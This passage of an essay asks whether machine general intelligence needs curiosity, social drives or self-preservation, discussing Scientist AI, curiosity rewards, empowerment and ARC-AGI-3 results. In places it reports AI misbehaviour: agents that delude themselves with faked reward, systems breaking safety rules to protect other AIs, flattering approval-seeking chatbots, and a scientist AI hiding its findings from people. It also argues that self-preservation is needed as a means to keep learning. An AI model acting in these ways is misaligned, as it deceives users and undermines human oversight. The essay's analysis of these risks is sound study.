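The case for treating a wish to know as essential is weakest when the system only has to answer questions. Someone else has supplied the question and the evidence, and the system needs only to find the best explanation. This can still be extremely hard. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. That would be a missing ability, which a stronger wish to know wouldn't necessarily supply.

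Zahavy's main example suggests a limit to what curiosity can do. He uses general relativity to argue against the theory that creativity is a kind of data compression, because Einstein had so little data to compress. In 1911 Newton's theory of gravity already predicted almost everything that astronomers could measure. The best-known exception was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. A learner whose curiosity was a reward for better predictions would have gained very little by replacing Newton's theory, and might have gained more by studying something it predicted poorly, such as the weather.

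### The solar cell

Choosing experiments seems to need curiosity more, since the system has to look for evidence. Byrnes's example of an AGI trying to invent a better solar cell shows why a mature system may not need curiosity even for this.

Suppose one solar cell in a batch of a hundred produces more current than the design should allow. A curious engineer would take it apart because it's strange. The AGI would also take it apart, but because it has learned from experience that surprises often lead to better cells.

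A beginner has no such experience. Unless it can calculate the value of information, as AIXI does, it has no reason to prefer the strange cell to the other ninety-nine. This is why Byrnes thinks a beginner needs the drive.

Somebody gave the AGI the goal of inventing a solar cell, so the example shows how a system can choose experiments without curiosity, but not how it would choose a question to study.

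Even a system with a good reason to find something out may not experiment. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to discover. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of gathering new evidence. This is sensible if the aim is a high score. It might also be sensible for a curious agent, since the logs contain information, and human scientists read the literature before experimenting.

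### Agents that seek only knowledge

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has studied agents that seek only information, the opposite extreme from Byrnes's solar-cell inventor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such an agent has the advantage of never having to choose between exploring and collecting a reward, because it only explores.

The agent needs a measure of information. It can start from the same mixture of weighted hypotheses as AIXI, which gives a probability $\xi(e \mid a)$ that action $a$ will lead to observation $e$. One option is to seek the observations that are hardest to predict, by maximising their entropy:

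$$H(a) = -\sum_e \xi(e \mid a) \log_2 \xi(e \mid a)$$

The other is to seek the observations that should change the agent's beliefs the most, by maximising information gain:

$$IG(a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid a) \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid a, e) \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid a, e)}{w(\nu)}$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the probability of hypothesis $\nu$ before the agent acts, and $w(\nu \mid a, e)$ is its probability after the agent sees the result. Both formulas cover a single action. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) defines the agents over a finite lifetime, so they plan to collect as much information as they can before it ends.

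Suppose that an agent considers two theories equally likely and can choose one of four actions.

| Action | Entropy of the result | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a measurement whose result both theories predict exactly | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Roll a fair eight-sided die | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Run a test that identifies the right theory 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Run a test that always identifies the right theory | 1 bit | 1 bit |

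Given a choice between rolling a die and running a decisive test of a hypothesis, an entropy-seeking agent will keep rolling the die because the outcome stays unpredictable, while an information-seeking agent will run the test. The two agents would behave identically in a world without randomness, but the real world has randomness, so a machine meant to do science should be rewarded for information gain.

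Knowledge-seeking agents may also be less likely to fool themselves. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau compared how agents with different goals would use a device that let them feed themselves false observations. An agent designed to maximize reward can use it to show itself a constant signal of full reward. An agent designed to predict its observations correctly can show itself a blank screen, which is perfectly predictable. But an agent designed to learn about the world gains nothing from observations it has made up.

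A machine scientist driven only by curiosity has no reason to fake the data it learns from, which is an argument for giving it that drive. It might still fake the data it shows to other people, or not publish at all, because its curiosity concerns only its own knowledge.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes to leave out the drive to know along with every other goal. His 2025 design, Scientist AI, has two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses them to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is meant to have plenty of intelligence, very little ability to act and no goals.

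The system would still take part in experiments. It forms several competing theories from the existing data and proposes experiments likely to distinguish between them. People carry out the experiments and add the results to the data, and the process repeats. To estimate what an experiment would reveal, the system assumes one of its theories is true, simulates the result, and repeats this for other theories and experiments.

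Scientist AI estimates information gain, the same quantity that an information-seeking agent maximises. Bengio and colleagues would train the component that proposes experiments to favour those with a high expected gain. A reward for expected learning is very close to curiosity in the engineer's sense, so Scientist AI might have this drive in one component while having no goals as a whole. However, the component can do little to act on it, because it learns from simulated results and people run the real experiments.

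*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how Scientist AI could learn from human writing without picking up human drives. A language model that learns to continue the sentence "I don't want to die" may learn to behave like someone who doesn't want to die. Scientist AI would instead be told that a certain person wrote this sentence on a certain date. It would then have to explain why the person wrote it, and so would learn about the fear of death as a fact about people. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated drives could explain some strange behaviour in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

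Developers also can't reward the system for what happens after people read its predictions, or choose between versions of it on that basis. Bengio and colleagues call such a system "disinterested" because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. If a task needs agency, for example for creative thought, separate code that people can inspect would supply it.

### Can a scientist have no goals?

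*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that science works best when a system actively looks for information, so a passive one will fall behind. It also argues on theoretical grounds that nobody can work out what causes what without acting on the world or making causal assumptions. For example, weather records show that barometers fall before storms, but not whether the falling barometer causes the storm. The simplest way to find out is to push the needle down and see whether a storm follows.

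A commenter replies that useful causal assumptions are easy to find. For example, causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they say that one thing causes another. The timing rule fails for a barometer, which falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. Trusting people's causal claims works, but another reader answers that a system relying on them would be indexing human knowledge, not doing science.

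The theoretical objection is strong against a system that has access only to records. It is weaker against Bengio's research cycle, in which people run the experiments and report the results. Those people needn't direct the research, just as a laboratory technician can follow instructions while a scientist decides what to test. The practical objection remains that waiting for people to do the physical work is slow.

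A goal-free system could also influence the world. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that people act on predictions, so several different predictions may each come true if announced. Suppose a funding agency asks the system whether a new kind of battery will work within ten years. If the system predicts success, the agency funds the battery and it works, but if the system predicts failure, the agency spends the money elsewhere and the battery fails. Either prediction would be correct, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the system gives.

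In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. This removes the choice but also makes the forecast less useful to the agency, which wants to know what will happen if it acts on the advice. In the 2026 version, the system can predict the effects of announcing each answer, and separate code chooses between the self-fulfilling answers by rules that people can check.

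In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argues that the paper's distinctions between Scientist AI and reinforcement learning break down at high levels of ability. A reply defends the more modest claim that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes and the longer the period over which it does so. That seems right, but limiting such rewards would only make goals less likely, not rule them out.

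Bengio has since moved towards agents. He told Rob Wiblin, in an interview recorded in April 2026, that an honest predictor can be turned into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely. The agent then takes an action that scores well. He believes similar safety guarantees can apply to such agents, although the proofs in the 2026 paper don't cover them. Nobody has yet built Scientist AI at full scale, so the argument that science is possible without drives remains theoretical.

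If the argument works, such an agent could plan and order experiments while getting its goal entirely from a user. It might even qualify as Bennett's artificial scientist, which needs motives. The original Scientist AI would not qualify, because it can't perform experiments, though it could still pass Hassabis's test.

### Which questions matter?

Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, thinks that breakthroughs depend on asking questions that aren't obvious. He argues that a student with top marks can answer everything, but science needs one who "sees and questions what everyone else missed". He suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it can't know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions.

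Warren seems to have been that sort of scientist. Curiosity may partly explain why, but curiosity alone is a poor guide to importance. Suppose the number of hairs on a man's head could be any of 65,536 values, all equally likely. Counting them would yield 16 bits of information. Finding out whether a malaria vaccine works, when the chances are even, would yield one bit. An agent that seeks only information would count the hairs first, unless the vaccine result would tell it much more about the rest of the world.

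People were curious long before they did science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) holds that the scientific method originated only once, in seventeenth-century Europe. If so, science required something besides curiosity, such as habits of testing and recording.

To choose research questions well, a system needs some standard of importance. A funder could supply one by asking it to reduce deaths from infectious disease. Choosing questions would then resemble choosing experiments, because the system could estimate which discoveries would save the most lives. A system could also learn from the history of science which questions turned out to be fruitful and use this to rank new ones, which would take judgement but not a love of discovery.

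However, a system trained on past judgements may inherit past prejudices. If it had been trained on the judgements of gastroenterologists in 1979, it might have ranked Warren's bacteria near the bottom. Its designers could set aside part of its time for unpromising oddities, as some funders do for human researchers, but they would have to decide how much time and which oddities. A drive to investigate surprises might allocate that time more efficiently. Perhaps nobody can write down a good standard of importance, in which case a rich set of human interests might be the best substitute.

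There is little evidence about which method works, because people still choose most of the research questions. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, human scientists are better than AI at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says "people still set our research priorities". By that description, it doesn't meet a criterion that requires science without human direction, however good its results are.

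Giving a system the question doesn't guarantee good science either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. The agents already had their questions, so a lack of interest in finding questions can't explain the rejections. Two cases are too few to show whether a stronger drive to investigate would have helped or whether the agents needed better judgement.

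### Criticism from colleagues

Human scientists rely on rivals to find their mistakes, and rivalry is partly a social drive. Researchers want credit for discoveries, enjoy proving each other wrong and dread retracting a paper. A machine without these feelings might seem to lack the motives that lead scientists to catch and avoid errors.

An AI system can answer criticism without fearing embarrassment. Bengio and colleagues want people or other AI systems to be able to question any step in Scientist AI's explanations, as scientists do in peer review. The system has to justify the step or lower its confidence, and embarrassment wouldn't improve the justification. A system can also criticise others without seeing them as rivals. If it is trying to design a better solar cell, it has good reason to check a colleague's claim before spending a month on it.

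An AI that does science without human direction does need social skill, because colleagues sometimes try to deceive it, though nature, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* remarks, does not. If a company reports a record-breaking solar cell the week before it seeks investment, a good reviewer will take the timing into account. Scientist AI's way of recording claims suits this task because it treats "the company says that the cell broke the record" as something to explain, and the explanation may be that the cell did break the record or that the company needs the money.

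Social drives can make criticism worse. A chatbot that seeks approval may praise a bad experiment because the user is proud of it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a sports pundit makes cautious predictions to protect his credibility, even when the evidence supports confident ones. And if current systems have picked up a tendency to protect other AIs, as *AI Safety* suggests, an AI reviewer might be too lenient with an AI author.

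A community of machines would still need disagreement, because a thousand copies of the same system would probably overlook the same mistake, however frankly they criticised one another. Designers could give the machines different training data or starting assumptions, or reward some of them for finding errors. Such a reward isn't a social drive, because it doesn't depend on who made the errors.

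### What a machine scientist needs

**Curiosity** is needed only as a means. A system has to seek out new evidence to choose good experiments, but a goal such as inventing a solar cell can give it enough reason to do so. If Byrnes is right, the grade would be "needed in training" for a system that starts with no knowledge. Curiosity's grade is least certain for choosing questions, since nobody has shown that a system can reliably pick important ones with or without it.

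**Social drives** are not needed. A scientist needs social skill to judge other people's claims and respond to their objections, but a wish for approval can get in the way of both.

A machine doing science needs **self-preservation** only as a means to finishing its research, and needs it less than in many long jobs, because others can continue a scientist's work. Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742, but other astronomers had his calculations and knew when to look. A machine's successor could likewise take over its data and notes.

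## Open-ended learning with self-chosen goals

A machine scientist can work on a question set by a funder, but a more demanding view of general intelligence requires a system to keep learning new things indefinitely and to decide for itself what to learn next.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the first half of this criterion precisely. In its definition, an observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later artifact, $T$. The size of the error is $\ell(t,T)$, and its average is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

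Novelty means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. For every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a $T'$ beyond $T$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that a longer look at the series makes any given later artifact easier to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the observer keeps getting surprises, but the old channels don't help to predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable. A machine that designs better and better aircraft could meet both conditions for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the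 designs, or for an alien who already knows far more about flight.

Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for *superhuman* intelligence, but they use "AGI" to mean human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. Making open-endedness a test of AGI therefore goes further than they do. The argument for such a test is that people already learn in an open-ended way, both individually and as a society.

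Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't require any particular motive. They count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, even though its goal was to win. They also count biological evolution, which has no motives. A definition of AGI based only on open-endedness would therefore not itself require curiosity.

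### Choosing goals as well as methods

A system can be very good at learning without instructions how to reach a given goal, yet never choose a goal of its own. A tourist who works out how to use an unlabelled ticket machine is learning without instructions, but he already knows that he wants a ticket. A child who decides to find out how high she can pile the sofa cushions has chosen the goal too.

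In a 2022 research survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues call a learner "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it invents and pursues its own goals. A typical autotelic program picks a goal, such as stacking two blocks, tries to reach it, and checks whether it has succeeded. It rewards itself for success, uses the result to improve, and then picks another goal. Patients who act only when someone prompts them would not count as autotelic, however well they did on a cognitive test.

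The designer still has a lot of influence. If a program can only choose where to put the blocks, it will never decide to paint them. The program also needs some way to choose between goals, because most random goals are either trivial or impossible. One common method, which comes from research on curiosity, is to favour goals at which the program is currently improving.

### How engineers build curiosity

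The simplest intrinsic reward is prediction error. If $o$ is what the program observes and $\hat{o}$ is what it predicted, the reward is:

$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = \lVert \hat{o} - o \rVert^2$$

A familiar corridor gives almost no reward, so the program leaves it for somewhere new, but random static can trap it. Schmidhuber's alternative rewards learning progress, the fall in error from one attempt to the next:

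$$r_{\text{progress}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose a robot can spend each session either watching a screen of static or pressing buttons that light lamps according to a hidden rule. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that are wrong if it chooses the same activity every session.

| Session | Static: error | Static: progress | Buttons: error | Buttons: progress |
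|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | 40 | – |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A robot rewarded for error would watch the static forever, because the static gives a reward of 50 per session and the buttons never give more than 40. A robot rewarded for progress would press the buttons until it had mastered them and then look for something else to learn.

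Progress is harder to measure than error. In a real experiment, the robot might by chance get 53% of the static wrong in one session and 47% in the next. That looks like 6 points of progress, more than it made in its last session with the buttons. If the designer subtracts setbacks from the reward as well as adding gains, such flukes roughly cancel out over time. The robot also has to try an activity more than once before it can tell whether it is improving, so it needs some other reason to make the first attempts.

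### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of artificial curiosity was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984. To earn any points, the player has to climb down ladders, swing on a rope and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. Pressing buttons at random almost never gets the player that far. In 2015 DeepMind's learning program matched or beat people at many Atari games but scored zero on this one.

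In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues gave a program playing Montezuma's Revenge a bonus for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. It explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two without the bonus. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues passed the average human score. Their program earned a bonus when it failed to predict the output of a second neural network, which they had set at random and left unchanged. That output depended only on the current screen, so the program could get better at predicting it on familiar screens and didn't have to predict which screen would come next.

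Once that program had collected all the points it had learned to get, it sometimes jumped back and forth over a moving skull, apparently because dangerous situations were still hard for it to predict.

These results are good evidence that curiosity can help when rewards are rare, but they don't show that it was necessary. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained a program on a single recording of a person playing, starting it near the end of the recording and gradually moving the start back. It did far better than Burda and colleagues' program. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues beat that program by a similar margin with one that stored promising places, returned to them and explored from there. Their program favoured places it had rarely visited, but novelty wasn't part of its reward.

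### Would a curious machine be interested in anything useful?

Rewarding progress keeps a learner from fixating on static, but the learner could still fixate on Rule 110, a tiny program that repeatedly recolours a row of black and white squares, each according to its own colour and its neighbours'. The patterns it makes are endlessly complicated but not random, so a learner could keep finding deeper regularities in them. Byrnes worries that a curious AGI might run Rule 110 internally forever, making real progress the whole time while ignoring the physical world. He therefore suggests adding a second drive, to attend to people and technology.

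The brain's version of that drive may be very crude. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes describes evidence that the brainstem's inborn face detector responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Such a detector could still be enough to orient a newborn toward its mother.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AGI and the brain, disagrees. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that the main drive behind human intelligence is towards empowerment, which roughly means having more influence over the future. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines empowerment as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. In the version Cannell prefers, the channel runs from the agent's actions $A$ to the later state of the world $S'$:

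$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S')$$

Here $I$ measures, in bits, how much the choice of action determines what happens, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose. Suppose an agent in a locked room can bring about four different outcomes, or sixteen with the key. If the result of each action is certain, its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits without the key and $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits with it. The agent therefore has a reason to pick up the key before it has any use for the other rooms. It has no such reason to run Rule 110 in its head, because doing so doesn't increase the number of outcomes it can bring about.

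Cannell argues that a drive for empowerment comes to focus on people without being designed to. A baby grows up surrounded by speech, so any competent learner will begin to model it. The baby then discovers that it can summon a parent by crying but has no influence over things like clouds. Cannell thinks the mechanism that lets infants learn to control their limbs also leads them to try to influence their parents' beliefs, and that the desire for status grows out of this. Curiosity also serves empowerment, since an agent that can predict the world better can usually steer it better.

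Cannell cites experiments that offer some support, in which simple programs rewarded only for empowerment moved to the middle of rooms, used keys and escaped from predators. He also acknowledges loopholes. If empowerment measures an agent's influence over what it *sees* rather than over the world, a mirror is nearly ideal because it shows everything the agent does. In a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would have the same effect. He therefore prefers to measure influence over the state of the world.

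Byrnes and Cannell disagree about what a learner can do at the start. Byrnes objects that infants can't realistically calculate which actions will empower them. He thinks evolution instead gave them cruder drives, such as a fear of heights, that tend to empower them. Cannell replies that a general learning signal is enough and that evidence from neuroscience and machine learning supports this. But *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* accepts that an untrained agent can't seek empowerment until it can predict the effects of its own actions, so it first has to explore and learn about its body. The agent therefore has to rely on curiosity, or on something simpler, at the stage when Byrnes fears that curiosity will lead it astray.

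Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about how much of human social life needs drives of its own. Byrnes points out that some people care much more about status than others, and that this seems to depend partly on their genes. That would be strange if everyone merely learned that status is useful. Cannell thinks status-seeking is almost entirely learned, but that altruism and empathy have some inborn basis.

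Byrnes's argument is more convincing for a learner that starts from nothing, and Cannell's is more convincing once the learner has a reasonable model of the world. Even then, empowerment may not be the right description. Cannell cites data from Atari games and Minecraft in which seeking information matched human play better than seeking empowerment did, though he notes that the researchers could only approximate empowerment.

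For present AI systems, the choice of training data can serve the same purpose as a drive to attend to people. A language model doesn't need a built-in interest in humans, because almost all of its training text is by or about them. Hughes and colleagues make the related point that models trained on human writing have learned what people find interesting, so they can help open-ended systems choose which discoveries to pursue.

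### ARC-AGI-3

The most prominent test of learning without instructions is a set of small video games created by the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their names are codes to avoid giving hints. The first level is easy and acts as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

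The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The often-repeated claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

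The score for each level compares $a$, the number of actions the AI takes, with $h$, roughly the median number among the people who completed that level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

| Model | When, in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up with the provider's memory features |
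|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scores rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a provider's set-up.

Astra's two scores differ because of what it could remember between moves. A "harness" is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

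OpenAI had already measured how the test harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the game from scratch. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

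Memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best result under the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because Sol used the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%.

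### Does winning these games take curiosity?

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure four abilities, including goal-setting, in which a system decides what to aim for using "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But the official instructions to the model include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The model therefore has to discover what winning consists of, but it doesn't have to find a reason to play.

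The human testers also had a financial incentive, since they received $115 to $140 for a session plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation excluded a few who had apparently misunderstood how the payments worked and so rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones. Some of the others were no doubt curious as well, but the baseline doesn't separate the effect of curiosity from that of the $5 reward.

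The scoring penalises curiosity for its own sake, so the ideal player, like AIXI, explores only as much as winning requires. Suppose a typical person needs 20 actions to finish a level. A system that also takes 20 gets full marks. If, after working out how to win, it spends 10 more actions finding out what a blue block does, its score falls to $(20/30)^2$, or 44%.

A program with something close to curiosity won the foundation's 2025 preview competition. The program, from Tufa Labs, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and explored on that basis, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both it and the runner-up as searching as widely as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. Frontier language models scored below 1% when the full test came out the following March, though on different games. Wide exploration was evidently better than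 not understanding the game at all, but Astra's approach of writing itself compact notes on the rules was better still. Astra then used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The model had the same training under both harnesses, so any drives it had gained from that training were the same too. Better memory was enough to raise its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, so a missing drive can't have held it back under the Standard harness. This fits the earlier evidence that reward-maximising agents can explore without a bonus if they have a usable memory.

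It's unclear whether curiosity helped to produce Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description that leaves open whether any of the rewards were for novelty or learning progress. Astra therefore can't serve as a removal test for curiosity in training.

Astra's result shows that a machine can learn unfamiliar games without instructions about as efficiently as people can, but not that it will find things to learn when nobody has given it a game. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it is considering how a future test might measure open-ended innovation. Such a test would be hard to design, because a prompt telling the system to innovate would again give it a goal.

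### Learning from other people

The best argument that open-ended learning needs social drives is that people seldom learn alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People copy closely and teach deliberately, so each generation can start roughly where the last one stopped. No individual, however curious, could get from stone tools to jet engines alone. Chimpanzees invent useful tricks and sometimes pick them up from each other, but the tricks rarely build on one another.

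Tomasello attributes much of this to motivation. From about the age of one, babies point at things simply to share their interest in them, whereas apes that point usually want something. Children also copy more than they need to. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a transparent box, including some steps that plainly did nothing. The chimpanzees tended to skip those steps, while the children tended to copy them. Copying every step is a good way to learn a craft whose steps the learner doesn't yet understand.

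Colas and colleagues apply a similar idea to machines. They draw on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children first think with other people and later by themselves, for example by talking themselves through a puzzle as a parent once did. In one of their experiments, a simulated partner described what an agent had just done. The agent adopted the descriptions as goals and then recombined the words to invent goals that nobody had mentioned, much as someone who knows the phrases "paint the fence" and "build a boat" can think of painting a boat. Colas and colleagues argue that agents without a culture to learn from will probably never have as wide a range of goals as a person has.

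This is a convincing case that open-ended learners need culture, but a less convincing one that they need social drives. A child needs a reason to watch her grandmother knit, and affection or a wish to belong may provide it. A language model receives knitting patterns without needing such a motive, because its developers put them in the training data. The partner in Colas and colleagues' experiment also gave the agent its descriptions whether or not the agent cared about the partner.

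Text leaves things out. Someone who has read every book about pottery will probably still ruin her first few pots, and apprentices learn partly because they want to please the master watching them. But a robot could also watch the master, with the goal of making good pots rather than pleasing anyone.

The ratchet also requires people to pass on what they find. A machine with a far better memory than ours might keep learning long after people could no longer follow it. Its discoveries would still be novel to us but no longer learnable, so by Hughes and colleagues' observer-based definition it would stop being open-ended for human observers. To avoid this, it would have to explain its discoveries well, which takes the social skill of understanding what its audience already knows. That skill doesn't require liking the audience. A teacher who dislikes children can still be good at explaining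 fractions, and a machine could explain itself because its designers rewarded it for being understood.

### Grades for an open-ended learner

Curiosity is **built into the criterion**, at least if "self-chosen goals" means that the system learns things for their own sake, because a lasting tendency to pick goals that are new and learnable is curiosity. On a looser reading, a system could also qualify if it chose its own learning goals in order to gain influence, as Cannell's agent would. Curiosity would then be needed only as a means. The grade depends entirely on the requirement that goals be self-chosen, since AlphaGo was open-ended without choosing its own goals.

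Social drives are **not needed** by a system that gets its culture from human writing. But the case for them is stronger here than under most of the other criteria, because a system that had to acquire culture for itself might never do so unless something drew it to people. For that system, social drives would be graded "needed in training".

Self-preservation is **needed only as a means** to learning, because a system must keep running to keep learning. Open-ended learning has no end point, so shutting down at any time would cut it short. Curiosity doesn't guarantee caution, as the program that kept jumping over the skull showed. It could take that risk and still keep learning because the game restarted every time it died.

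## Keeping oneself in existence

Some biologists and philosophers think only systems that have to keep themselves in existence can have real intelligence. On their view, a machine with nothing to lose can at best imitate it. An animal that misjudges a jump, for example, can't start again the way a program playing a video game can.

### New uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue for this view in detail in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They start from "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's word for what the surroundings offer a creature, whether helpful or harmful. For example, a step offers the chance to climb.

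Engineers design an engine block to drive a car, but it can also hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody could write a complete list of its uses, and one use doesn't follow from another, since knowing that the block holds down paper tells you nothing about coconuts. Roli and colleagues think a general intelligence has to find such uses as it needs them, as people do when they plug a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. The rest of their argument goes roughly like this:

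1. An object has countless properties, and only something with a goal can tell which of them matter.
2. Having a goal means wanting something, and "one must have needs to want something".
3. Needs belong to organisms, which have to keep rebuilding themselves in order to exist.
4. A computer program doesn't rebuild itself, so it has no needs and no goals of its own.
5. A program therefore can't find a use for something unless that use was already implicit in the description of the world it started with.
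6. Since AGI requires finding such uses, no program can be an AGI.

The claim about needs connects intelligence to survival. A cell's enzymes run the chemistry that makes those enzymes and the membrane that holds the cell together. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-making. Roli and colleagues argue that once a cell can also regulate its own boundary, it can respond to things as good or bad *for itself*. They count bacteria as agents, but they don't mean that the cell is conscious.

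Two later papers develop the same idea. Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. *Naturalizing relevance realization* adds that pursuing a goal means anticipating the results of one's actions, and that even the simplest creatures do this.

### The robot and the coconut

Roli and colleagues extend the argument to robots. They imagine one whose goal is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. The robot bumps into the block by chance and registers that it is hard and sharp. It cannot tell that these properties will help it open coconuts and that the block's shift to the left won't. If the job takes several such discoveries, the robot has no sign of progress until the coconut breaks.

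This example doesn't support the link with survival very well, because the robot already has a goal. Its difficulty is in searching, and a hungry castaway would have the same difficulty. Hunger gives her a reason to open the coconut but doesn't help her think of looking for a sharp corner. Experience of hard edges and brittle shells does, and a robot could learn the same things from practice or from human writing.

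Roli and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply. They say that a learning program's categories are implicit in its training, and that its designers decide what counts as improvement. They compare a program's world to a set of Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only those the bricks allow. A person can use tape and a knife to combine the bricks in other ways.

But a robot with an arm can pick up a knife too, and "implicit" can be interpreted very broadly. Language models have since learned to win the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules nobody explained to them. All the possibilities in these games existed in advance, as a defender could point out, because the games consist of a fixed grid and a few controls. But a person also has a fixed set of muscles and senses, and everything she invents is some combination of what they can do. To sustain the argument, its defenders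 need a way to tell real novelty from mere combination that doesn't depend on whether the inventor is alive.

Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions arise from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a LessWrong discussion, replies that this seems to be an obscure way of saying "memory", and that language models have gigabytes of it in their weights. This is a good answer to the point about history but not to the one about upkeep, because the weights do nothing to keep the computer running.

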